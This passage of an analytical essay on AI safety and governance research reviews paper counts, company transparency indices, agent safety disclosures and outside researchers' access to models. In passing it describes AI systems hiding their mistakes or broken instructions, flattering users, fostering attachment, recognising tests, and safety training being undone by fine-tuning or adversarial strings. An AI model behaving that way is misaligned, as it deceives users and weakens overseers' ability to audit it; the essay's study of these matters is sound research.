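Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, applied this method to generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or code. They collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They used a keyword search and then a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which the model sorted into eight categories. They ran a separate keyword search for high-stakes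 uses and risks of AI products.

Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. By this count, the universities published 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527.

The companies' safety research was mostly about testing models and alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend. Only 4 percent of all company papers and 6 percent of university papers covered the high-stakes topics. The table gives the number of papers on each topic and the number the companies would have published at the universities' rate.

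| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Ratio | Company papers at the universities' rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 | 23 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 | 23 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 1.2 | 12 |
| Behaviour | 16 | 6 | 2.7 | 7 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 | 7 |
| Audits and standards | 15 | 7 | 2.1 | 6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

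Overall, the universities published 2.3 papers for every company paper. The ratios for misinformation and medicine are far higher, and chance probably doesn't explain them. Most of the other differences are small. The companies published about as many papers on behaviour, which covers persuasion, addictiveness and models that flatter their users, as the universities' rate would predict. They published twice as many as predicted on accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors. Wrong answers annoy paying customers, so commercial motives can also lead companies to do research.

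The paper's text doesn't always match its tables. Strauss and colleagues put the overall ratio at 2.5 to 1 and write that it widens to "3 or 5 times" for misinformation and medicine, which understates their result. They mention 57 university papers on medicine, but the table lists 53. They total the papers on high-stakes topics at 217 and 67, but the rows add up to 220 and 70. With 70 papers, the companies' share would be 4.6 percent, which rounds to 5. The gaps on misinformation and medicine remain despite these errors, but the errors matter more for a headline that compares 4 percent with 6.

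### How much AI research companies do

Strauss and colleagues also write that companies carry out the "vast preponderance" of AI research, although their sample has more than twice as many university papers as company papers. The company papers were more influential, with 119,845 citations against 78,858 for the university papers. The true lead is probably larger, because the data leave out an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations.

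Universities also publish more than companies in the wider field. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, used a language model to classify the authors' employers for 44,832 AI preprints from 2025. The model could not classify about 16,500. Of the rest, 65 percent came only from academic institutions, 9 percent only from industry and 26 percent from both. The researchers checked 50 of the unclassified papers by hand and found that 62 percent were academic and 30 percent mixed.

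Companies build most notable AI models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, lists 87 notable models from industry in 2025 and one from academia.

### Explaining the gaps

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and ideas about existential risk for the limited research on AI products in use. Detailed logs can reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, which no company wants to publicize. People worried about existential risk, the possibility of AI destroying humanity or permanently ruining its future, tend to see the model itself as the danger. As a result, they argue, these people study the model in the laboratory and pay less attention to the product in use.

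In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about better ways to train models on human feedback, and 19 were about translating a model's weights into concepts that people can understand. Only one was about building simple demonstrations of deceptive AI to test safety methods on. None was about the risks of AI systems interacting or how to limit the damage from a model that works against its developer.

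Delaney and colleagues asked whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful, so companies have good reason to pay for it. Demonstrations of deceptive AI bring fewer of these benefits, and Delaney and colleagues expected this work to progress slowly without outside funding. Many people who fear existential risk want this research, so commercial incentives can leave gaps that both camps complain about.

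Neither explanation accounts well for the universities. They don't sell chatbots, yet 94 percent of their papers were also on topics outside the table. If the companies had matched the universities' rate on every topic in the table, about 94 of their 1,527 papers would have covered those topics, instead of 70. Company incentives might explain that difference, but they can't fully explain why both groups devoted such a small share of their papers to these topics.

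One likely reason so few papers study AI products in use is that university researchers seldom have the usage data they would need. Another is that a researcher can run a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with automatic scoring, in an afternoon, while a study of hospital patients takes permission and months of work. Strauss and colleagues estimated that even among papers on testing and evaluation, only 15 to 35 percent dealt substantively with products in use, with little difference between companies and universities.

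Funding may also affect what gets studied. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016) reports interviews with twelve researchers from industry and academia. Some in industry thought academics should pursue the big ideas that business had no financial reason to study, but interviewees also knew that funding for such work was hard to get. Twelve people recruited through one another's recommendations can't represent a field, and the interviews are ten years old, but the problem they described would produce the pattern in the table.

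Universities are also an imperfect baseline because companies influence them. Over a quarter of the preprints that Maganur and Kejriwal could classify had both university and company authors, and Strauss and colleagues think that ideas about existential risk spread from companies to university research centres. If so, comparing universities with companies will understate the companies' effect on what both study.

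### What a count misses

A count of published papers leaves out research that companies keep private. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons for not publishing safety research, including competition, security and the effort of writing a paper. Google DeepMind's output in the Strauss data fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, before the press reported its stricter publication rules.

Selective publication can make a company appear to do proportionally more or less safety research than it does. Suppose a company has 100 projects, 20 of them on safety. It publishes half of the safety projects but only one in eight of the others, because publishing more of the others would help competitors. Outsiders see ten papers of each kind and conclude that half of the company's research is about safety, when the true figure is a fifth. If the company held back embarrassing safety results instead, outsiders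 would underestimate the share.

Trends in published research at single companies are hard to interpret. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blog post, used a language model to classify 59 posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind from their titles alone. Safety's share was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI, but the blogger admitted that Anthropic's product teams might just have started posting more. A commenter objected that leading developers rarely share research that makes their best models more capable, so the published share is a poor measure of how they divide their effort.

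Keyword searches cause other errors. Strauss and colleagues list "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician" as their terms for medicine, which would miss a paper about a chatbot's advice to patients if it used none of those words. The search also returned papers that had little to do with risk. Only 26 percent of the medical papers and 18 percent of the finance papers counted as safety and reliability research. The rest could include a paper about a program that predicts share prices.

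Mistakes in the software can matter too. Delaney and colleagues had to correct their first version because faulty code had dropped relevant papers.

Even a perfect count wouldn't show how much research a topic needs. Five papers on copyright seem few compared with the nearly 30 copyright lawsuits against AI developers that Strauss and colleagues mention. They suggest using lawsuits as a guide to what researchers should study, which at least bases the need on something outside the research. But lawsuits are more likely when a harm has an identifiable victim who can afford a lawyer, and judges may need legal analysis more than another computer science paper. One large research trial can also be more useful than fifty small ones. As in the chlorine dispute, a literature can grow for decades without answering the question people outside it are asking.

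### The opposite complaint

Strauss and colleagues think alignment gets too much of the field's attention, but many people who work on it complain that it gets hardly any. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) estimated that safety made up only about 2 percent of AI research. It found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, using a very broad definition and a model that sometimes included irrelevant papers. ETO's later figures, in *AI safety*, imply about 56,000 articles for 2019 to 2024.

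Both complaints can be correct, because alignment can be a large share of safety research while safety research is a small share of AI research.

The 2 percent figure now understates safety's share of papers at the leading conferences, where computer scientists publish much of their best work. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 count of 55,794 papers at three of these conferences, puts safety's share of accepted papers at 0.3 percent in 2019 and 8.3 percent in 2026. The number of safety papers rose from 9 a year to 999, even though the 2026 figure covers only two of the three conferences. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found a similar rise among 69,290 papers at ten conferences, from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025.

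In a third count, by Stanford HAI, papers on "responsible AI" have stayed at about 8 percent of the output of the big general conferences since 2019. That category includes privacy, fairness and explanations of how models reach decisions, so it was already large before frontier models existed. The count also depends on keywords. Stanford HAI found 641 papers on security and safety at six conferences in 2025, while the 55,794-paper count, which used a language model, identified 744 safety papers at just three of those six. Different definitions explain some of the difference, since Stanford HAI counts explainability separately, but its keywords may also have missed newer vocabulary.

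Silva's figures support both complaints. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 94 percent relied on automated scores, 1.1 percent studied people, and only 0.8 percent, or about 17 papers, drew on deployed systems, which supports Strauss and colleagues' complaint. In support of the other complaint, only 28 papers were about scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or controlling a model that can't be trusted. Most of the rest were about interpretability, attacks on models and alignment training.

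The 55,794-paper count includes 101 papers on the same four risks. It covers 2026, the year with the most safety papers, and its model may have classified papers differently. A second language model agreed with Silva's on 98 percent of the first screening decisions, but on only 85 percent of decisions about whether safety was a main concern of a paper. The size of a small category can therefore vary a lot between counts. Still, the 101 papers are only about 4 percent of the safety papers in that count.

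Silva's concern is harm to Black people. None of the safety papers named a Black community in its title or abstract, and only eight mentioned race. Silva acknowledges that this is partly because, under the definition of safety used, most work on social bias counts as ethics. Silva therefore also examined the language of all 254 papers that focused on race, in any field, and found that only three described racial harm as a safety problem. By Frickel and colleagues' definition, safety research on racial harm and research on controlling dangerous models can both be undone science, because people outside powerful institutions are asking for both.

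Few papers cover both AI safety and AI ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used keyword scores to class 45 percent of 6,442 papers as purely about safety, 46 percent as purely about ethics, and under 10 percent as mixed. But the evidence that safety has crowded out the study of present harms is weak. Silva found that ethics kept a share of between 5 and 7 percent while safety grew, and that the number of ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025. At the technical conferences, the ethics share did fall, to 4.2 percent by 2025. Safety may have crowded out ethics there, or the conferences may have attracted many new authors with other interests.

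### Who pays for safety research

Budgets would be better evidence of priorities than papers, since one paper can cost a thousand times as much as another, but none of these counts includes spending totals. The 55,794-paper count includes a search of the safety papers' acknowledgements for funders' names. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long paid for work on catastrophic risks from AI, appears in 120 of roughly 2,300 papers, and the next largest philanthropic funder appears in ten.

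One foundation therefore dominates philanthropic funding in this sample, but its name appears on only about 5 percent of the papers. The share of safety papers linked to any safety organisation or funder on the list fell from 5 out of 9 in 2019 to 150 out of 954 in 2026. Most of the growth in papers came from researchers with no such link. The search missed some links, and ideas can spread without grants, but these numbers are hard to reconcile with the claim that a few donors control the field.

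The acknowledgements are not enough to tell whether company money has a similar effect. Google DeepMind had an author on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. These figures cover only authorship, so they can't show the industrial selection that Holman and Bruner modelled.

### A gap that began to fill

Some gaps in the research close over time. Strauss and colleagues found no papers in their sample on chatbot addiction or on people forming relationships with chatbots, although users' families had already begun to sue. Stanford HAI now describes a small but growing body of research on AI companionship.

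INTIMA, a benchmark from 2025, has 368 prompts of the kind people write to an AI companion. Researchers used it to test whether models encouraged users' attachment, such as by acting human or agreeing when they shouldn't, or kept some distance, such as by sending the user to other people. All the models tested, including versions of OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude, encouraged attachment more often than they kept their distance. The balance differed between developers, so it is at least partly under their control. A benchmark like this measures only how models respond, so it can't show whether users become lonelier.

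Zhang and colleagues came closer to real use by analysing more than 35,000 conversation excerpts from an online community for users of the companion app Replika. They identified six kinds of harm, including verbal abuse, encouragement of self-harm and violations of privacy. Users chose what to share, so the excerpts can't be used to estimate how common any of these harms is.

Strauss and colleagues counted no research of this kind, although an early version of the Replika study was online in October 2024, five months before the end of the period they covered. They may have missed it because its authors worked at institutions outside the count or because it didn't use their search terms.

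## Reviews of company disclosures and interviews with developers

Counts of research papers leave out the documents that customers and regulators are most likely to consult about a model, such as its system card. To find out what these documents cover, researchers make a checklist of items they want to see, decide what would satisfy each one, then search the public documents and score each item. Usually a second person also scores some or all of the items, which shows how much the result depends on the scorer.

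For the company selling the coding agent, one checklist item might be how often the agent hides that it broke an instruction. Reviewers using a lenient checklist would accept the sentence "we test our agent for honesty", while those using a strict one would require a rate and a description of the test. If reviewers find no rate in the company's disclosures, the company may still have an unpublished one.

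### Scoring reports on social impact

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, collected 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. Volunteers scored how much detail the reports gave on seven kinds of social impact:

- 0 if the report contained no evaluation of that impact
- 1 for a vague mention, such as "we check for bias"
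- 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method
- 3 for enough detail to understand the test and put the result in context

A report could score 1 on environmental and financial costs just by naming the hardware, because a reader could roughly estimate the costs from that. Two people separately scored 390 of the items and gave the same score to 85 percent.

First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party reports averaged 2.64. The table shows how often release reports omitted a topic and how many third-party results the team found. One third-party paper can supply many results because it may test many models.

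| Topic | Release reports with nothing on it | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|
| Work of data labellers and content moderators | 92% | 0 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |

Only 15 of the 186 release reports, or 8.06 percent, mentioned the people who label training data and moderate content.

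### Why outsiders scored so much higher

The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 is misleading, because outside sources could hardly score zero. The team scored every release report on all seven topics, so a developer that wrote nothing about privacy got a zero for privacy. But it found outside papers by searching for evaluations on each topic, using phrases such as "evaluating foundation models on" plus a keyword. A paper about bias therefore counted under bias and got no zero for ignoring privacy. The labour row is empty, but it would contain at least 211 third-party scores, nearly all of them zeros, if the team had scored outside sources the way it scored release reports.

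The published figures allow a rough correction. The 186 release reports had 1,302 scores, of which 873 were zeros, and the average was about 0.56. Without the zeros, the average is about 1.7. Outsiders still gave more detail, but the gap is about half as large. Reuel and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allowed for the year, the type of organisation and whether the weights were public, but it can't correct for the missing zeros because they aren't in the data.

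Format probably explains some of the remaining difference. An academic paper can devote ten pages to one test, while a system card has to cover dozens. Outsiders also score poorly when they lack the underlying facts. Their reports on models from Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek averaged only 1.0 on financial costs.

The scale measures how detailed a disclosure is, regardless of the quality of the test. A developer that tested 27 variants of a model and fully described the test of the best one could still score 3.

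### Universities and governments also report little

Release reports from industry and non-profits both averaged 0.56, compared with 0.77 for academia and 0.36 for government bodies. Poor reporting therefore extends beyond companies. The academic average covers only eight models, though, and academia's lead came mostly from reporting on environmental costs and unequal performance, but companies reported more than universities about bias.

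A staff shortage might explain a thin report from a university project, but it is a poor excuse for a company with thousands of employees. The differences between companies are also larger than those between sectors. Google averaged 1.30 and Meta 1.18, while xAI scored zero on every topic for all three of its releases.

### The fall in environmental reporting

The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. These quarters had only four and eleven models, but the average by year also fell, from about 1.7 for the 17 models of 2022 to about 0.6 in both 2023 and 2024, and about 0.2 for the 47 models released in the first nine months of 2025.

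The average disclosure score can fall without any developer changing how it reports, if developers that never reported start releasing more models. Anthropic, for example, scored zero on environmental costs in all nine of its release reports, so its reporting on them did not decline. Showing that a developer chose to stop reporting requires comparing its later reports with its earlier ones.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the energy use and carbon emissions of its training. In 2025 it gave neither figure and pointed readers to its computing suppliers' sustainability programmes. Meta continued to report its training emissions, which it put at 1,999 tonnes for Llama 4.

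### Too hard to measure, or easier to leave out

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people to find out why reports leave so much out. Five worked at for-profit companies, and the others at non-profits, universities and a civil society group. The interviewers showed participants graphs of the trends before asking for explanations, so the answers are informed guesses about those trends and can't independently confirm them.

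The paper argues that the gaps on privacy and labour exist because even well-meaning developers lack reliable methods. One company employee said that designing new ones takes a very long time. The paper attributes the gaps on environmental impact to developers giving reporting less priority after they had shown they could do it. Another employee said the subject had become touchy and companies "don't want to make themselves look bad".

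The second explanation is convincing for any developer that used to publish the figures. Emissions are hard to estimate because they depend on where the electricity comes from, and some suppliers won't reveal where their data centres are. But these difficulties don't explain why a company that once produced an estimate can't do so now.

Difficulty explains less of the missing reporting than the paper suggests. Outsiders produced 162 privacy results, for example by testing whether a model leaks personal information from its training data, so methods exist even if nobody has agreed on a standard one. On labour, the psychological harm of reading violent material all day would be hard to measure. But reporting what workers earned and which country they lived in requires no new science, and the paper's appendix lists existing standards, including the Fairwork principles from the Oxford Internet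 Institute. Most of the missing reporting on labour looks to me like a choice, or at least neglect.

For bias, the interviewees gave both explanations. A university researcher said that bias depends so much on context that no evaluations exist for it. A company employee said that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Each explanation could hold for different companies, or for different tests at the same company.

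None of this shows how often developers ran a test and didn't disclose the result. The interviewers' list of questions included one about unreported internal evaluations, but the paper doesn't say how anyone answered it.

### One hundred questions for each company

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores every company on the same 100 yes-or-no questions, so when one developer says that something is too hard to report, readers can check whether its rivals report it. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) states that the index is also meant to encourage companies to share more.

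In the 2025 edition, 34 questions are about what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 are about the model itself, and 36 about its use. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports. The team compiled reports on six more, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents. Two people scored every answer separately and agreed on 89 percent. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

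The average final score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. Google scored 41 and OpenAI 35. The paper gives Anthropic's score as 43 in one place and 46 in another, so small differences between companies don't mean much.

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
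| Measures against theft of the weights | 8 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Evidence of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its capability tests | 2 |
| Cost of building the model | 2 |
| Sources of licensed training data | 1 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

The last item matters because a model can do well on a test by remembering questions it saw in training. Without that figure, outsiders don't know how far to trust the capability results that 12 of the companies published. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its model, either. Of all the subjects, companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, satisfying 15 percent of the questions on average.

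### What the falling scores mean

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. The fall in 2025 is partly due to changes in method. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 questions unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and made several others stricter. They also scored a different set of companies. Seven of the 23 developers they contacted wrote their own reports, compared with 14 of 19 for *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024).

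More closely matched comparisons still show some decline. Of the nine companies in both editions, seven scored lower in 2025, though IBM rose from 64 to 95. Some companies also withdrew earlier answers to questions that hadn't changed. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power but no longer named one, and AI21 Labs no longer gave the size of its training data. Several large developers became less open, but the difference between 58 and 40.69 doesn't measure by how much.

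### When companies admit to withholding

Some companies now explain why they don't disclose information, which is more informative than leaving an item blank. Anthropic replied that the information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 items. Amazon acknowledged not disclosing 33 items and Google 30. Anthropic's replies are the clearest evidence in any of these reviews that a company chose not to disclose, because calling information proprietary implies that the company has it.

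Google gave more specific reasons for some of its refusals. It said that details of computing power could help competitors copy its methods, and that details of training data could help an attacker plant harmful material there. For environmental impact, it cited the lack of a standard method. This argument that disclosure is difficult is weakened by the fact that two rivals, IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, published the energy and water used in their final training runs. Figures calculated in different ways are hard to compare, but Google could publish its method along with its figure.

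Wan and colleagues infer from the wide range of scores that openness is largely up to the company. IBM scored on all 34 questions about what went into its model, while Midjourney and Mistral scored on none. But some companies have more to lose from openness than others. IBM estimated the total cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million, so its training methods are probably worth less to a competitor than those behind a frontier model. Developers disclosed the least about computing power for the models that probably took the most to train. Lawsuits give companies another reason to withhold information about their training data, and Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion.

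### Agents with no safety results

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed products such as coding agents and found that developers published plenty about what their agents could do and little about safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found the same imbalance. It used new criteria and covered fewer agents in more depth, so the two editions can't be compared to measure a trend.

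The later review covers 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025, with 45 items on each. The team read public documents and tried some of the products, but ran no tests. Eight items per agent concerned safety and evaluation, and 135 of the resulting 240 entries were empty. The developers of 25 agents had disclosed no internal safety results, and the team found no information about third-party testing for 23 agents. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight items. Manus and Moonshot AI had information on one each.

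Staufer and colleagues wrote "none found" where they saw no public information, and "none" only where they could confirm that something did not exist. The reviewers may have missed a document for some of the "none found" entries. The team gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

Only four agents had their own system card. The others had at most documentation for the underlying model, which is a serious gap because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. A company could build a coding agent on a well-documented model, let it delete files, and never publish a test of the combination.

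Sometimes no single company has all the information. HubSpot lets businesses set up their own agents, which run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and its customers can't inspect the models, but HubSpot could still test typical set-ups and publish the results. It reported that an outside firm had tested its security but did not disclose the method or findings, which would score 1 on the scale that Reuel and colleagues used.

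Nine of the 30 agents had published capability test results, but many of these had no published safety results. Staufer and colleagues interpret this as a weak form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish general safety principles but are selective about the evidence. The pattern is consistent with this interpretation, but good capability scores also help sell a product, so companies would publish them first even if they had nothing to hide about safety.

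### Do the scores reward paperwork?

A company can raise its score on a checklist without making its product any safer. Reuel and colleagues warn that drawing attention to gaps could encourage superficial compliance.

The Transparency Index shows that the effort a company puts into paperwork affects its score. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the Index team compiled. Almost all of IBM's answers followed the format of the sample answers the team had sent out. On some questions, a company could earn a point by stating that it lacked a figure and naming the supplier that had it, which is useful to know but doesn't disclose the figure itself.

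Having information on all eight safety items doesn't show that an agent is safe, or that it is safer than an agent with fewer items completed. Claude Code has information on all eight, but it is also one of the eight agents for which Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns. This doesn't mean it is more dangerous than an agent with no reported problems, because popular products attract more security researchers and a secretive company's problems may never become public.

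Still, in 2024 companies published new information on an average of 16.6 items for the index. An earlier study had found that 11 of the 16 companies that promised the US government to protect their models' weights had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. A year later, eight of the 13 companies in the index had described their measures, some of them because the index team had asked. Companies tend to answer the questions that are least burdensome to answer, so their scores may rise while the most important gaps remain.

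The checklists also miss what companies tell governments or one another in confidence. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that model providers increasingly share information privately, and that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on such disclosure. A developer's public score could therefore fall even as a regulator learns more about its models.

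## Studies of outside researchers' access to models and data

A researcher who can't find a figure in a company's disclosures may try to measure it herself. Suppose customers complain that the company's coding agent has hidden more of its mistakes since its last update, and she wants to check whether they are right. What she can find out depends on how much of the system she can access. The levels of access are the public chat product, a programming interface, fine-tuning (training the model further on examples she chooses), the model's internals, its training data and documentation, usage logs, and the company's unreleased models.

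Limited access to models can keep researchers from starting a study. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed twelve AI researchers. Seven of them, all based mainly at universities, said that access to models often determined which projects they pursued. One said that without a practical way to fine-tune a model, "I basically won't be able to do the project". Publication counts don't include studies that never began, so interviews are one of the few ways to learn about them.

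Bucknall and Trager sorted 66 safety papers by how the researchers accessed the models they studied. Of the 37 papers from private firms, 26 used only models built by the researchers' own organisation. Only one of the 18 university papers did, while ten used only downloadable models and five used only a programming interface. The difference in access is very large, although the sample probably overstates how much of the research firms do, because it began with papers from five AI organisations and added papers that cited them.

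### Has the agent changed?

With only the public product, the researcher has to type in every task by hand. She also has to have started before the update, because the old version disappears when the new one arrives. Suppose she managed 400 tasks with each version, and the old one hid a mistake in 20 of them and the new one in 32. The rates are 5 and 8 percent, and the standard error of the difference is

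$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{400} + \frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{400}} \approx 0.017,$$

or 1.7 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap of at least 3 points about once in twelve such comparisons, so she can't be confident that anything changed.

A programming interface lets her send tasks automatically. If she runs 2,000 with each version and each version's rate stays the same, chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the difference. Some interfaces also show the probability the model gave to each of several possible next words, which can reveal a small shift before it has much effect on the output.

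Researchers need old versions of a model to stay available. Those whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed asked for this, and a year later some developers offered it. With support from the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) reviewed six developers in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*. Google listed fixed versions of Gemini and the dates when it would withdraw them, but most of the six still did too little to make their versions clear and stable.

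Even a large difference in a product's outputs doesn't show that the company retrained the model. Developers surround a model with filters and extra instructions that they can change at any time. Harrington and Vermeulen mention two image generators, DALL-E and Gemini, that added words to users' prompts so that pictures of people would be more diverse. Pictures made before and after such a change would differ even if the model was the same. A customer may need to know only that the product changed, but comparing the pictures doesn't explain why it did.

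Black-box access means sending inputs to a system and reading its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a good case that every audit needs at least this much access. It provides evidence about the actual system, works whatever the system's design, and is easy to repeat. But the paper overstates the case by saying that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. The interface used for testing may have different filters from the product, and recent models sometimes recognise a test.

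### Permission to test

Many safety tests break the developer's terms of service. For example, testing whether a model will help with a crime requires asking it to, which the terms usually forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public interest research. The artist Reid Southen, a co-author, had helped to show that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation.

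Enforcement was often lax, so fear of a ban may have stopped more research than actual bans did. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers choosing milder attacks, avoiding images, or sharing results only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had gone ahead with such research, so it can't show how many others gave up on the idea.

Some researchers also feared lawsuits under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, though the risk is probably smaller than it sounds. Harrington and Vermeulen point to a 2021 Supreme Court ruling that people with legitimate access to a database don't break that law by using the database for an improper purpose. Sending forbidden prompts through an ordinary account is arguably just a breach of contract, but Harrington and Vermeulen thought the law was still unclear enough to deter people.

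Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow set rules, such as reporting flaws promptly, leaving other people's data alone, and keeping details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it would try not to ban these researchers and would restore any accounts it banned by mistake. The proposal would not let the company be the only judge of good faith, whereas Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time did.

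The main difficulty is that developers can't easily tell researchers from criminals, because both try to make the model misbehave. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance and answer for any misuse, or that independent reviewers could hear appeals after a ban. Developers can lift the usual restrictions when they want to. At a public hacking event in 2023, four developers supplied models through interfaces designed not to ban people for inappropriate prompts. But the participants worked on secured laptops, which would be hard to arrange for researchers around the world.

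OpenAI extended its safe harbour to cover academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still concluded that none of seven major developers offered comprehensive protection, but it relied on the same review of policies, so it is weak evidence about what had changed by 2025.

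In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with security researchers, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. It builds on one for ordinary software that many organisations already use, according to SiliconANGLE. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* reports that organisations adopting the safe harbour promise not to take legal action against good-faith testers. But researchers are protected only from those organisations, and CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of their own programmes. OpenAI chooses the members of its testing network and assigns their work, and some members take part for as little as five to ten hours a year.

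Developers also run programmes that give researchers free or cheaper use of their models. Harrington and Vermeulen found that applicants had to describe their plans, that a decision took about four weeks at Anthropic and four to six at OpenAI, and that the selection criteria were unclear. Anthropic also donated credits to a US government research programme, but not for research on model safety, which OpenAI's donation of $1.25 million in credits did cover.

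By choosing among applicants, developers could produce the industrial selection that Holman and Bruner modelled, but checking for it would require the rejected applications, which only the developers have.

### Fine-tuning and internals

If the researcher finds that the updated agent actually hides fewer mistakes, she might want to know whether the company removed the habit or only suppressed it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. If fine-tuning the agent on a few examples of concealment brings the habit back, the update may only have suppressed it. The examples might instead have taught the agent the habit anew, so she should run the same training on a similar model that never had it.

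Black-box tests are also poor at finding rare failures. If one input in a million triggers a failure, the chance that 10,000 random inputs include at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.01.$$

A researcher who can only query a model would need to try about three million random inputs for a 95 percent chance of finding a failure that occurs on one input in a million. With white-box access, meaning full access to the model's internals, she can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output and use this to guide her search for failures. Casper and colleagues report that such searches also find strings of apparent gibberish that make a model misbehave and that a person would be very unlikely to think of.

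They also argue that outputs can reveal a fault but can't prove that there isn't one. Suppose an auditor worries that a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics. If a program reading the model's internal activity could not tell whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be good evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers to the user's politics. The logic is sound, but a capable model almost certainly keeps track of what the user has said, so the program could usually identify the user's politics, and the auditor would still have to find out how the model uses that information.

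Google took the opposite view when it lobbied the European Union in 2021, saying that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google was right that reading code or weights doesn't by itself reveal how a model will behave, but an auditor with white-box access can also run every black-box test.

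When Casper and colleagues wrote, the known voluntary audits of leading closed models had used black-box access and limited documents. Some evaluators have since received more. In a discussion of the mid-2026 post *Model access for third-parties*, one commenter noted that OpenAI had given METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards before the model's release. Such a version lets an evaluator see behaviour that safeguards would block, but it doesn't by itself give access to the model's internals. The post also lists outsiders' inability to fine-tune the best models as one of their disadvantages.

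### Training data and documentation

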